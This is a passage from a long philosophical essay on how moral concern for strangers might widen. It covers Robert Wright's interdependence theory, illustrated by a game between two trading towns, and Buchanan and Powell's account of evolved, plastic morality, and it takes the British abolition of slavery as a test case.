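Concern for the other town can also lead the towns to trade, even without any future meetings. Suppose they will meet only once, but Ashford gives Birch's payoff a weight of *w* compared with 1 for its own. If Ashford expects Birch to trade, trading is worth 4 + 4*w* to Ashford and raiding is worth 6 − 2*w*, so Ashford will trade if *w* is at least a third. If it expects Birch to raid, trading is worth −2 + 6*w* and raiding back is worth 1 + *w*, so it will trade only if *w* is at least 0.6.

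Someone who watched these towns trade peacefully for twenty years could not tell whether *w* was 0 or 0.5, so peaceful dealing does not prove concern. The towns' behavior at a meeting they both knew was their last would reveal more. Most of Wright's historical evidence is of peaceful dealing between parties who expected to meet again.

The model also shows that a non-zero-sum relationship may not protect the weak. Suppose Ashford becomes so strong that when both towns raid, it gets 5 and Birch gets −3. Trade would still produce the larger total, 8 against 2. But Ashford now does better from permanent raiding than from permanent trade, so the threat of ending trade can't restrain it, even if the towns are certain to meet again. Wright had noticed this problem in *Evolutionary Ethics*, a chapter of *The Moral Animal* (1994). He argued there that a shared moral code leaves everyone better off,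 because without one people's mistreatment of each other would roughly cancel out. He added that this holds only if neither side is "a vastly more proficient villain than the other". That condition did not hold for Kant's trading states, which could do far more harm to most of the people they visited than those people could do to them.

### From restraint to sympathy

Wright has to explain how people who only refrain from harming foreigners might come to care about them. In the Beliefnet article he grants that most people feel a nearby friend's suffering more than a distant stranger's, but he gives two reasons why the gap is shrinking. More people have friends overseas, thanks to business travel, international organisations and online chat groups. Television also makes it harder to picture foreigners as monsters, because it lets Americans see Russians close up, as Greeks never saw Persians.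 Television works through exposure rather than interdependence, so Wright's full argument depends on exposure as well as interdependence.

Nine years later, in *The Evolution of God*, he proposed a psychological mechanism he calls the moral imagination, meaning the ability to put oneself in another person's shoes. He adapted the book for Cato Unbound as *Why We Think They Hate Us* (2009). If a friend complains about an arrogant colleague, you remember someone just as maddening and feel her grievance, but if a rival makes the same complaint, you wonder why he whines so much. Wright argues that natural selection built this ability to expand towards people we can do business with and shrink from those we can't. He uses it to explain why Jewish, Christian and Muslim scriptures are tolerant in some places and belligerent in others. On his account, believers found tolerance in their religion when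 they stood to gain from dealing with outsiders. The New York Review of Books notes that he thinks they often did this unconsciously, not cynically.

If Wright is correct about the moral imagination, *w* isn't fixed, and years of trade could raise it. That would also help the towns, because a town that really cares about its neighbour can be trusted at a last meeting, when threats no longer work. This is the best reason to expect interdependence to produce real concern. But the moral imagination he describes should withdraw concern as readily as it extends concern, once the other side becomes a rival.

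Wright also thinks the moral imagination often goes wrong. He wrote that most Westerners and most Muslims gain or lose together, since discontent among ordinary Muslims helps terrorists recruit. But the Muslims Americans saw on television were Osama bin Laden, people burning American flags and crowds protesting, sometimes violently, against cartoons of Muhammad. Viewers correctly sensed hostility in these few and withdrew their sympathy from Muslims in general. He told Tricycle that worrying about the feelings of a disenchanted teenager in Pakistan makes intellectual sense but does not come naturally, so he values Buddhist meditation that cultivates compassion for all beings.

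All this is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Wright can say that the moral imagination is working as designed when sympathy follows shared interests and misfiring when it doesn't. A test would have to measure what people think they have at stake with a group separately from how they feel about the group.

Wright takes a bleaker view of moral feeling in *The Moral Animal*, where he describes intuitions about right and wrong as weapons for daily combat between individuals, and a moral code as a political compromise in which the powerful have the most say. He says people tend to find their rivals morally deficient, give more compassion to those of higher status and ignore the socially marginal. If so, growing interdependence should help the marginal least. Wright thinks that people who learn why their indignation feels so righteous will trust it less, and he suggests discounting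 it by about half, but he doesn't conclude that morality is a sham. Because his remedy depends on reflection, it is closer to Singer's argument than to the argument from trade.

Wright admitted in 2000 that some readers would find it disheartening to credit moral progress to "crass self-interest". He found this "cynical theory" oddly comforting. He reasoned that because self-interest persists and technology keeps advancing, the recognition that all people are fundamentally equal had been "in the cards all along". But self-interest might only make people polite to those who are useful to them, in which case technology could keep advancing without anyone recognising that all people are equal.

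### Norman Angell and the war of 1914

Wright's theory had an earlier test in the First World War. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, he wrote, and an invader who seizes these destroys them. He argued that if a German general looted the Bank of England, the collapse of credit would ruin German businesses as well. Four years later, some of the world's most closely linked economies went to war. The economist John Maynard Keynes recorded in 1919 that before the war Britain had sold more to Germany than to any other country except India, and bought more from Germany than from any other except the United States.

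Angell argued that war had become futile, though people often remember him as saying it had become impossible. The First World War largely supports him, since it impoverished most of the winners. It is harder to reconcile with Wright's claim that we can't hate people we need. In May 1915, after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, crowds in Liverpool, London and other British cities wrecked the shops of Germans who had been selling them bread and sausages for years. Whatever concern the trade had produced did not last once the relationship ended. One war can't refute a tendency, though, and political scientists have since compared thousands of pairs of states.

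The results conflict, partly because researchers measured dependence differently. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) studied the years 1950 to 1985 and found fewer military disputes between states whose trade with each other was large relative to their national incomes. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938, measuring each partner's share of a country's total trade, and found that heavy dependence made disputes more likely. A country that trades little may do most of its trade with one neighbour without depending on it much, so the two measures can rank the same pair of states very differently.

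Researchers also dispute the direction of causation, because states that expect to fight cut back their trade beforehand. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated effects in both directions together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that trade's peaceful effect reappears once the model properly accounts for distance and size, because large states close to one another both trade more and have more conflicts.

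Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) raise a difficulty that Wright doesn't discuss. Using data for 1950 to 2000, they found that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to fight, while countries that trade more with the world as a whole are more likely to fight any particular partner. Losing one supplier does less harm to a country that has many. So a more connected world could leave everybody dependent on foreigners without depending on any particular country, and "you need them too much to hate them" would then be true of fewer and fewer countries.

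Expectations matter too, as they do at the river crossing. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to last. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off its oil exports to Japan, which had made up roughly four-fifths of Japan's supply. In the model, this was a sudden fall in *p*. Japan's dependence then became a reason to seize oilfields in South-East Asia and attack the American fleet that might have stopped the invasion.

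All of these studies concern military conflict, so even the most favourable results are evidence only of restraint, not of wider moral concern. A government may stay at peace with a trading partner for decades while most of its citizens despise the people there.

### Connection that paid

Two parties can also gain from dealing with each other at the expense of a third. In the eighteenth century, merchants from Bristol and Liverpool advanced goods on credit to African merchants at Old Calabar, in what is now Nigeria. The historians Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson have described how the African merchants left people, often their own relatives, as security until they delivered the captives they had promised. This was a non-zero-sum relationship across a great distance, with a good deal of trust on both sides, but its purpose was to sell human beings. Slave ships took about 12.5 million people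 from Africa in all, and the merchants' regard for one another did not help those people.

The plantations are a still harder case for Wright. A planter in Jamaica depended on enslaved workers for everything he had, and that dependence was his reason for guarding and whipping them. He resembled the stronger Ashford, which does better from permanent raiding than from trade. In his lecture *Technology and Interdependence* (2003), Wright acknowledged that some people exploit others and, according to a listener's notes, said that somebody needs to intervene so that fairness prevails. This is sensible, but it means that interdependence isn't enough by itself. Someone also has to want fairness and have the power to enforce it. The historian Thomas Haskell thought that markets could make people want it, by training them to feel responsible for the distant effects of their actions. That idea is best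 judged against the history of abolition.

Trade can nevertheless bring abuses to light. Around 1900 Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool shipping line that served the Congo, noticed that ships came back to Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went out carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for the rubber, and that the officials of Leopold II, the Belgian king who ruled the territory as his own, were forcing people to collect it. Morel's campaign helped push Belgium to take the colony from Leopold in 1908. Some Liverpool merchants backed Morel because Leopold had shut them out of the trade, but most of the churchgoers who filled his meetings had nothing to gain. Much as Kant had said, people in Liverpool felt a violation of rights in the Congo, most of them because it had been exposed.

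Wright's theory gives us the least reason to care about people who can neither help nor harm anyone far away. He extends it a long way by pointing out that disease, economic collapse and resentment spread, so even the poorest stranger's misery may eventually affect us. That gives us a reason to care about a village where an epidemic might start, but hardly any to care about one where people are going blind. Yet people give money to prevent blindness in places they couldn't find on a map. Buchanan and Powell, who build their own theory partly on concern of this kind, observe in *The Limits of Evolutionary Explanation* that people increasingly reject group membership as a basis for moral status.

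### *The God Test*

Wright's latest book, *The God Test* (2026), applies the argument to artificial intelligence. He borrows from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought in the 1940s that telecommunications were becoming a planetary nervous system, joining human minds into a layer of thought he called the noosphere. Teilhard expected the noosphere to end national enmities, a prophecy that Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) calls premature. In *Nonzero*, Wright had joked that Teilhard's final state sounded like a "giant organic brotherly-love blob". According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, meditation has made Wright more willing to endorse the vision. In a passage that Undark's *Book Review* (2026) quotes, he now expects something that increasingly resembles a global brain, with both AIs and human brains as its neurons.

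Wright's moral argument rests mainly on the dangers of AI. In an episode of *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein and Wright discussed what happens if AI helps someone to build a biological weapon, or if a hacking program copies itself across borders. Wright said that no country can protect itself from these threats by national policy alone, because each needs to know what the others are building. Such threats make all countries interdependent, as the threat from Persia once made the Greek cities. Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* (2026) quotes him as writing that "shared trepidation can foster cooperation." He wants people to begin forming a true global community, with more international governance but as little centralised power as possible. In Nick Lichtenberg's *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (2026), he calls treating AI as an existential race with China a "suicidal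 ideology".

Several reviewers doubted that fear would have this effect. The New Republic objected that the threat of nuclear war has existed for 80 years and has made people neither wiser nor more cooperative. George Scialabba (2026), who largely agrees with Wright, noted that the cases for nuclear disarmament and for limits on greenhouse gases were just as clear, yet governments failed to act on them. The New Republic overstates its point, since the United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. In his 2003 lecture, Wright also pointed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the superpowers continued to regard each other as enemies while signing their treaties, so the record supports Wright on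 restraint but gives little support to his hope of a global community.

Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a blogger's review, makes a sharper objection. Two countries that both give up nuclear weapons may be no worse off, whereas AI brings immediate profits that a firm or state can keep for itself. The towns' game shows how much this could matter. Suppose that breaking an agreement while the other side keeps it is worth 9 rather than 6, and that each side gets 3 rather than 1 when neither keeps it. Self-interest then sustains the agreement only if the chance of further dealing is at least five in six, rather than two in five. The agreement also fails if neither side can see the other breaking it, and Wright accepts that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear arms. His answer is more connection, because he says countries that are fully engaged with each other and on good terms learn things about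 each other that no inspector would find.

Rozenshtein pressed him on how to get there, since even people hostile to China would like to cooperate with it if they thought they could. Wright answered that people need more cognitive empathy, which means understanding someone else's point of view. He recommends mindfulness meditation as one way to develop it, and hopes that AI models might help to teach it. Undark's reviewer sensed a dissonance in relying on the machines that Wright fears, and Publishers Weekly called his solutions overly simplistic. Wright says that cognitive empathy doesn't mean feeling other people's pain or agreeing with them, so a general could have perfect cognitive empathy with an army he intends to destroy. Better understanding might well prevent a war, but it wouldn't by itself lead people to give foreigners more moral weight.

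Rozenshtein also asked why the book drops the question of whether AIs might have moral standing. Wright answered that if an AI has subjective experience, then how people treat it matters, and that he doesn't rule out that AIs already have it. On his own account of the moral imagination, though, people lose the ability to see things from the perspective of anyone they regard as an enemy. So if fear of AI united humanity, it would also make it harder for people to notice if an AI had interests of its own.

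## The argument from evolved psychology: Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell

Allen Buchanan, a political philosopher, and Russell Powell, a philosopher of biology, start from concern for strangers who have nothing to offer, which Wright's theory explains least well. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they argue that people evolved a capacity for both narrow and wide concern, and that how dangerous the world seems largely determines which one develops.

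### Why some think wide concern must fail

Their opponents start from a widely held account of how morality evolved. Around 400,000 years ago, people began hunting large, dangerous animals with little more than stone-tipped spears. Nobody could do this alone, and hunters wouldn't keep joining if they expected one strong man to take all the meat, so groups that shared fairly and punished cheats ate better. But punishing a cheat is risky, and the rest of the group benefits without taking the risk. Many theorists conclude that punishing cheats could spread only if groups with enough punishers kept destroying or displacing groups without them, which would take frequent and deadly fighting. On this account, people who were generous to outsiders weakened their own side.

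Several writers have drawn political lessons from this. Haidt wrote that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish". The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that individual altruism fades with physical and cultural distance, and that an international legal order built on equal concern for all people is therefore a mistake. Buchanan and Powell call such writers "evoconservatives", and complain that they run together four claims:

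1. Inclusive morality is only an ideal, which people don't live by.
2. Any inclusive gains will not last.
3. Moral concern has already spread about as far as it can.
4. Attempts to widen it further will meet resistance.

Buchanan and Powell largely accept the fourth claim and reject the others. They point out that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out concern for fellow citizens, because a modern state contains millions of strangers, far more people than any prehistoric band. Anyone who thinks evolution permits concern for all of them, but not for foreigners, has to explain why the limit falls at the border.

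### The inclusivist anomaly

Buchanan and Powell use the term "inclusivist anomaly" for the parts of present-day morality that this account of evolution doesn't predict. Many people now reject group membership as a basis for moral status and think that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself. Human rights law requires governments to treat everyone in certain ways, whatever the local law permits. Many people also believe that severely disabled people have full moral standing even if they can never contribute to the group or threaten it. Such beliefs would have put groups competing to survive at a serious disadvantage by restricting their use of animals and their freedom to exploit weaker neighbours.

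The anomaly involves conduct as well as opinion, since voters pay for animal welfare inspections and disability services that bring most of them no benefit. But some of the evidence is weak. Buchanan and Powell cite a worldwide survey in which nearly half of people had recently helped a stranger, and a person who gave directions to a compatriot would count. Disability spending also goes mostly to fellow citizens. These examples show that people grant standing to those with nothing to offer, which is enough to count against the evoconservatives' view, but they provide little evidence of concern that crosses borders.

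Connectivity is one possible explanation of the anomaly. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that the rich can't safely ignore the poor for much longer, because the poor increasingly have the technology to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell reply that the harms of global poverty fall overwhelmingly on the poor, and that fear of retaliation can't explain concern for animals. If they are right, interdependence is weakest as an explanation of concern for the global poor and for animals, which are the cases that most need explaining.

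Another explanation is that people now see distant suffering. People may have evolved to feel for anyone suffering in front of them, because in a small band that person was nearly always a relative or a partner. Television could now be triggering the same response to people thousands of miles away. But Buchanan and Powell observe that in Rwanda in 1994 the killers murdered most of their victims at close range, and many victims were neighbours, so seeing someone suffer up close evidently doesn't guarantee sympathy.

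Buchanan and Powell agree with Singer that reasoning matters. They call people's ability to spell out, criticise and change the rules they follow "open-ended normativity". But people could reason long before they had inclusive moralities, and societies that differ in moral concern don't seem to differ in their capacity to reason. Reasoning can also protect a prejudice. Buchanan and Powell describe white Southerners who believed that black people were unintelligent and who, on meeting an obviously intelligent black person, concluded that he must have white ancestors. So Singer needs to say when reasoning widens concern and when it doesn't.

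### The water flea

Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality is adaptively plastic, meaning that evolution has equipped people to develop it in some surroundings and not in others. They compare it to the armour of some species of water flea, a tiny crustacean that grows spines and a helmet if it detects chemicals from predators while it is developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. On their account, people develop exclusive morality when they detect signs that once reliably accompanied danger from outsiders, such as attacks, disease or competition for scarce food.

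Exclusive morality also has disadvantages, because a group that fears or despises its neighbours loses the chance to trade with them, marry them or fight alongside them. Long-distance trade and marriage between groups are very old, so people who could adjust to circumstances would have done better than people who were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell add that moralities can be more or less inclusive, so inclusiveness may be more like a dial than a switch.

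Humans also differ from fleas in being able to learn of danger by hearsay. And for early humans, as Buchanan and Powell explain, mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, whereas the opposite mistake only cost them an opportunity. A little arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose that avoiding a stranger gains you nothing, dealing with a harmless one gains you *G*, and dealing with a dangerous one loses you *L*. If the probability that he is dangerous is *q*, dealing with him pays on average when

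(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

In a harsh place with no police, doctors or markets, *G* might be 1 and *L* 49, so avoiding strangers is the better choice unless fewer than 2 in 100 are dangerous. In a secure place, *G* might be 2 and *L* 8, which raises the limit to 20 in 100.

| Strangers believed dangerous | Harsh place (limit 2 in 100) | Secure place (limit 20 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
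| 1 in 100 | deal | deal |
| 5 in 100 | avoid | deal |
| 30 in 100 | avoid | avoid |

People who believe that 5 strangers in 100 are dangerous will avoid strangers in the harsh place and deal with them in the secure one. Hard times can therefore make people more hostile without changing what they believe about strangers. A rumour that raises their estimate from 5 to 30 has the same effect on people whose lives are as secure as ever.

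People can deal with strangers out of self-interest without caring about them, as in the example of the two towns at the river crossing. Buchanan and Powell accept this, and suspect that early people treated outsiders well mainly for this reason. They claim only that safety makes inclusive morality possible. Whether it develops depends on other things, including markets, communications, practice in taking another person's perspective, and moral argument.

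The philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke (2019) points out in *The Space Between* that a water flea can develop armour only during a short period, and then keeps its form for life. She thinks a trait that can switch on and off throughout life would suit the theory better. The difference affects how quickly moral concern could shrink. If people resembled fleas, those who grew up in safety would stay inclusive through a depression, and concern would shrink only as their children replaced them. If the trait can switch at any age, concern could collapse within months. Buchanan and Powell mostly write about how people develop, but their warnings about demagogues make more sense if adults can change too.

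### Three hypotheses

Buchanan and Powell build three hypotheses on this model:

1. Inclusive morality is a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which human morality evolved.
2. Gains in inclusiveness can erode if those conditions return, or if a significant number of people come to believe that they have returned.
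3. Ordinary mental biases, combined with bad social practices for forming and spreading beliefs, can make people wrongly believe that conditions are harsh. This is especially likely if people with power or prestige gain from spreading the false belief.

In these harsh conditions, groups compete fiercely for resources and produce so little that sharing with outsiders is dangerous. They also lack the markets and security arrangements that would let them cooperate peacefully. Outsiders may bring unfamiliar diseases or take a share of the group's food without contributing. Buchanan and Powell also expect inclusiveness and security to reinforce each other, since people who are less hostile to outsiders fight fewer wars and trade more.

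Part of their evidence for the first hypothesis is that condemnation of slavery and concern for animals became widespread only after productivity began to climb in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. But much else changed at the same time, and Britain's slave trade was near its height in the 1780s, so growing wealth was compatible with either kind of morality.

They also cite the sociologist Lincoln Quillian for the claim that prejudice rises in severe downturns. Quillian used a 1988 survey of twelve European countries and found more prejudice in those with weaker economies and more immigrants. That fits the theory, but comparing countries in a single year can't show that prejudice grows when an economy shrinks.

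Evidence from wars gives the theory mixed support. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies from more than 40 countries and found that people who had experienced wartime violence later cooperated more in their own communities. They also found some sign that people directed this generosity mainly at their own group. So war seems to strengthen group ties, as Buchanan and Powell say, but the review is much weaker evidence that war makes people more hostile to outsiders.

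The results for disease are worse for the theory. Buchanan and Powell rely on work by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that people in countries with more infectious disease tend to be more ethnocentric and authoritarian. Joshua Tybur and colleagues (2016) tested two explanations for this on 11,501 people in 30 countries. People in countries with more disease were more attached to traditional rules, but not more in favour of hierarchy and barriers between groups. If disease makes people hold on to their own customs without making them want to dominate or exclude other groups, then disease doesn't work like the predator's scent.

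The hypotheses are also hard to refute. When concern shrinks in a rich and peaceful country, Buchanan and Powell can say that people believed they were under threat. When it fails to grow in a safe country, they can say that old habits are slow to change. They answer that philosophers of science no longer treat refutability by a single observation as the main test of a theory, and that a theory should be judged by how much it explains. That's fair, but unless researchers measure beliefs about threat before they see what happens to concern, the theory could explain almost any outcome.

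### What connection can carry

Buchanan and Powell think that people can use the same tools, from the printing press to Twitter, to widen the moral circle or to shrink it. British abolitionists printed drawings of conditions on slave ships, and eugenicists printed calculations of how much "defective" families would cost the public. Which happens depends on whether anyone stands to gain from spreading fear, what means of communication they have, and whom the public trusts.

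The two uses may not be equally easy. Buchanan and Powell draw on the psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld, who found that young children sort people into kinds and assume that everyone of the same kind shares a hidden nature. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie adds that people readily generalise from one member's violence to the whole group, but not from one member's kindness. If so, a newspaper that reported one murder by an immigrant and one rescue by another would leave its readers more hostile to immigrants than before, even if both reports were accurate. Fear can also create a real threat, because a group that arms itself against an imagined enemy gives its neighbours a reason to arm as well.

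Connectivity also changes how harsh life actually is. Trade and shared medical knowledge have made many people safer and richer. But ships and aircraft spread epidemics, and the Great Depression travelled between countries through trade and finance. Buchanan and Powell think the Depression encouraged the belief that each nation had to control its own raw materials, by conquest if necessary.

Their theory could be distinguished from Wright's by comparing a poor port, where disease is common, crime is high and everyone lives by trading with foreigners, with a rich, safe inland region that trades little. Wright should expect people in the port to have wider sympathies, while Buchanan and Powell should expect this of people in the inland region, other things being equal.

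Buchanan and Powell find some encouragement in propaganda that describes people as vermin. They call it a back-handed tribute to inclusive morality, because nobody would need to deny that the victims were human unless most people thought that human beings deserved consideration. This would be a good argument if such language were new, but they also report extensive evidence that warring bands of hunter-gatherers dehumanised each other long before the gains that the propaganda supposedly acknowledges.

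### Does concern fail where people need it most?

The philosopher Hanno Sauer says in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) that Buchanan and Powell have conceded the argument to the evoconservatives. Poor and violent places most need wider concern, because discrimination there can end in genocide. If inclusive morality is a luxury good, it can't take hold in those places, so he thinks the evoconservatives would in practice be right where it matters most. He gives the example of big cities, which encourage liberal attitudes but can grow only after people have settled most of their tribal conflicts. The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly warn in their review of Buchanan and Powell's book that, if its theory is correct, climate change could be a disaster for moral progress, because it will make many people less secure and many more feel less secure.

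Sauer's remedy is to stop relying on concern. He compares moral progress to science. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the Moon, because they divided up the work and built institutions to store what they learned. Markets similarly let millions of people cooperate to make a pen without caring about whoever will write with it, and elections make ambitious politicians serve the majority to win power. Sauer grants that markets may also change attitudes, since people in market societies tend to make fairer offers in economic experiments. But he thinks the cooperation came first and doesn't depend on the change in attitudes.

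Buchanan and Powell are closer to this than Sauer suggests. They too recommend institutions that "economize on sympathy", and several of their proposals could start without wide concern. A government that cares only about its own citizens still has good reason to vaccinate them and police their streets. On the luxury-good hypothesis, this would make wider concern more likely later, so poor countries aren't necessarily stuck with narrow concern.

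Sauer's own examples offer limited help to a destitute foreigner. Markets serve people who have something to sell or money to spend, and elections serve people who can vote. He has as little to offer a market as he has to offer Wright's trading partners. A court that enforces human rights could protect him, but only as long as enough citizens are willing to obey its rulings on behalf of someone they don't need.

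Sauer also proposes working on disgust, which he thinks evolution constrains much less than it constrains empathy. People can come to find almost anything disgusting, or stop finding it so. In his view, powerful men in India who mistreat women often do so out of disgust and custom rather than a belief that women don't count. He notes that duelling and foot-binding, which shame had sustained for centuries, disappeared within about a generation. Changing what disgusts people is a promising way to end particular cruelties. But disgust probably evolved as a defence against infection, and on Buchanan and Powell's account signs of disease are among the things that trigger it against outsiders. If so, disgust may be hardest to remove in the places Sauer is worried about.

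### From less hostility to full concern

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept the theory as far as it goes, but deny that it can explain inclusive morality in the full sense. Buchanan and Powell describe human altruism as parochial, so removing threats should make people less hostile to outsiders without making them care as much about outsiders as about their own group. Buchanan and Powell also say that favouritism towards one's own group varies less with culture and circumstances than hostility to others does. In the health ministry example from the first section, a safer world might raise the weight on a foreigner's interests from −0.1 to 0.1, but the ministry would still choose one citizen over five foreigners.

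Buchanan and Powell answer that people can adopt rules that go beyond their feelings and create institutions to carry them out. Someone who feels nothing for refugees may vote to protect them because she thinks it right. The explanation then depends less on evolved feeling than on the capacity to make and revise rules, which they call open-ended normativity, and they explain much less about how that capacity works. In a largely admiring review of their book, the philosopher Allan Gibbard asks what makes one moral thought seem convincing and another easy to dismiss. His question matters because people can also revise their rules for the worse. Without an answer, the theory explains when concern is free to widen better than it explains why it does.

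Brownstein and Kelly would look for part of the answer in cultural evolution, in which some norms and skills spread and others die out. Movements such as abolitionism relied on norms and institutions that people had built up over thousands of years, though the movements may look sudden. Buchanan and Powell doubt that such theories leave enough room for critical reflection. The reviewers reply that reflection is one way new norms arise, so cultural evolution can include it.

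As another remedy, Persson and Savulescu favour looking for biomedical ways to strengthen people's moral dispositions. Buchanan and Powell object that this treats moral attitudes as biologically fixed. Persson and Savulescu deny this and say they consider attitudes more open to cultural influence than Buchanan and Powell do.

### Was morality born in war?

The theory and its opponents share an account of prehistory that may be wrong. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of warfare from the period when morality is thought to have emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that war in the proper sense came only after farming, when people had enough surplus to cope with hostile neighbours. Buchanan and Powell rely instead on evidence from modern psychology. Bias towards one's own group appears in every culture and emerges at about age three, which suggests to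 them that it is partly innate.

Clarke thinks three years is plenty of time to learn it, because most small children get food and comfort from relatives who look like them and hear adults talk about rival groups. She also objects that a story about hunting and war leaves women out. Human babies are helpless for far longer than chimpanzee babies, yet hunter-gatherer mothers give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. They could do this only by sharing the work with grandmothers, older children and others. Looking after several infants takes patience and an understanding of what others need, and sharing the work means judging whom to trust. On this account, women extended care beyond their own children long before anyone extended it to strangers.

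Clarke claims only that the evidence fits her story equally well, not that the story is true. She allows that it may make little practical difference, since mothers can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens their children, and their care also depends on circumstances. Buchanan and Powell could accept her version, because their case against the pessimists requires only that people are able to respond in either way. Her version is a bigger problem for the evoconservatives, since they inferred a fixed limit on moral concern from a history of constant war between groups.

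## The abolition of slavery as a test case

Singer, Wright, and Buchanan and Powell all have to explain why people would make sacrifices for distant strangers who can do nothing for them in return. The best documented case of many people doing this is the British campaign against slavery. On 22 May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London bookshop and printing house and formed a committee to end Britain's slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an Act to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies, though most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

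In 1787 slavery looked permanent. The historian Adam Hochschild, quoted in the journal *Revolutionary History*, estimates that well over three-quarters of the people then alive were in some form of bondage. According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most Britons who thought about the slave trade at all took it as a fact of life. It took place "beyond the line", a phrase people used for distant places where they expected less of one another morally.

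*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, reports that most Britons considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but that no significant group wanted to do anything about it before the early 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown built his book *Moral Capital* (2006) around this gap between holding a value and acting on it. In an interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares it to eating meat, which he thinks people know to be cruel and unnecessary but do anyway. So most Britons already granted Africans some moral standing. The puzzle is how their concern grew strong enough to outweigh the appeal of cheap sugar, which is more a deepening of moral concern than a widening.

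### Did slavery stop paying?

If slavery would have ended anyway, its abolition is weak evidence about moral concern. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists then turned against the West Indian planters, whose business was declining and whose protected prices burdened everyone else. He was answering a tradition of British self-congratulation over abolition. The historian W. E. H. Lecky, for example, had counted the crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations.

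Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving part of its own economy. The figures Kaufmann and Pape collect support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807, when Parliament was voting to cut off the colonies' supply of labour. Over the next 35 years the colonies' sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while that of rival slave economies more than tripled.

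Most specialists now agree with Drescher that slavery was still profitable when Parliament abolished the trade. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders anywhere in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid. Some historians still think that a glut of sugar shortly before 1807 made MPs less attached to the trade. Wartime interests also helped the abolitionists, who in 1806 persuaded Parliament to stop British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign and newly captured colonies, a measure they could present as a blow against the enemy. Economic and wartime interests may therefore have influenced when Parliament acted, even though abolition itself was not profitable.

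Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 people in the campaign, many of them sailors who died of disease off West Africa, and that it cost the country about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss | Average yearly share of national income, 1808–67 |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
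| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total, as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78% |

The separate items add up to 1.95 per cent, so some of them probably overlap. More importantly, most of the total is business that Britain gave up, and its size depends on a guess about how the slave economy would have grown. The philosopher William MacAskill compares forgone profits with actual spending when he says in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the campaign cost several times what Britain now spends on foreign aid. The government spent about 0.14 per cent of national income on patrols and compensation, less than the 0.23 per cent that Kaufmann and Pape report rich countries giving in untied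 aid between 1975 and 1996.

Even so, many supporters of abolition knew that they would lose by it. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted to give slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and officials expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years to pay for it. The enslaved received no compensation. The navy kept patrolling for slave ships through several wars, and around 1850 the patrols took more than 14 per cent of the fleet. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on how MPs voted when opponents tried to end the patrols. Gwee and Tan found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

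### Thomas Haskell's argument about markets

In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), Haskell argued that capitalism helped to cause abolition because markets changed what people felt responsible for, not because they made abolition profitable.

He began with a puzzle. Most of us think it would be good to save a stranger from starving, we know that strangers are starving now, and we do little about it without feeling like murderers. But if we could feed one of them by pressing a button on the desk, leaving it unpressed would feel very much like killing. Haskell concluded that feeling responsible depends on what we know how to do, and he set out four conditions for feeling obliged to relieve a stranger's suffering:

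1. We accept a moral rule that tells us to help strangers.
2. We see ourselves as causally involved in the suffering, if only because we could stop it and don't.
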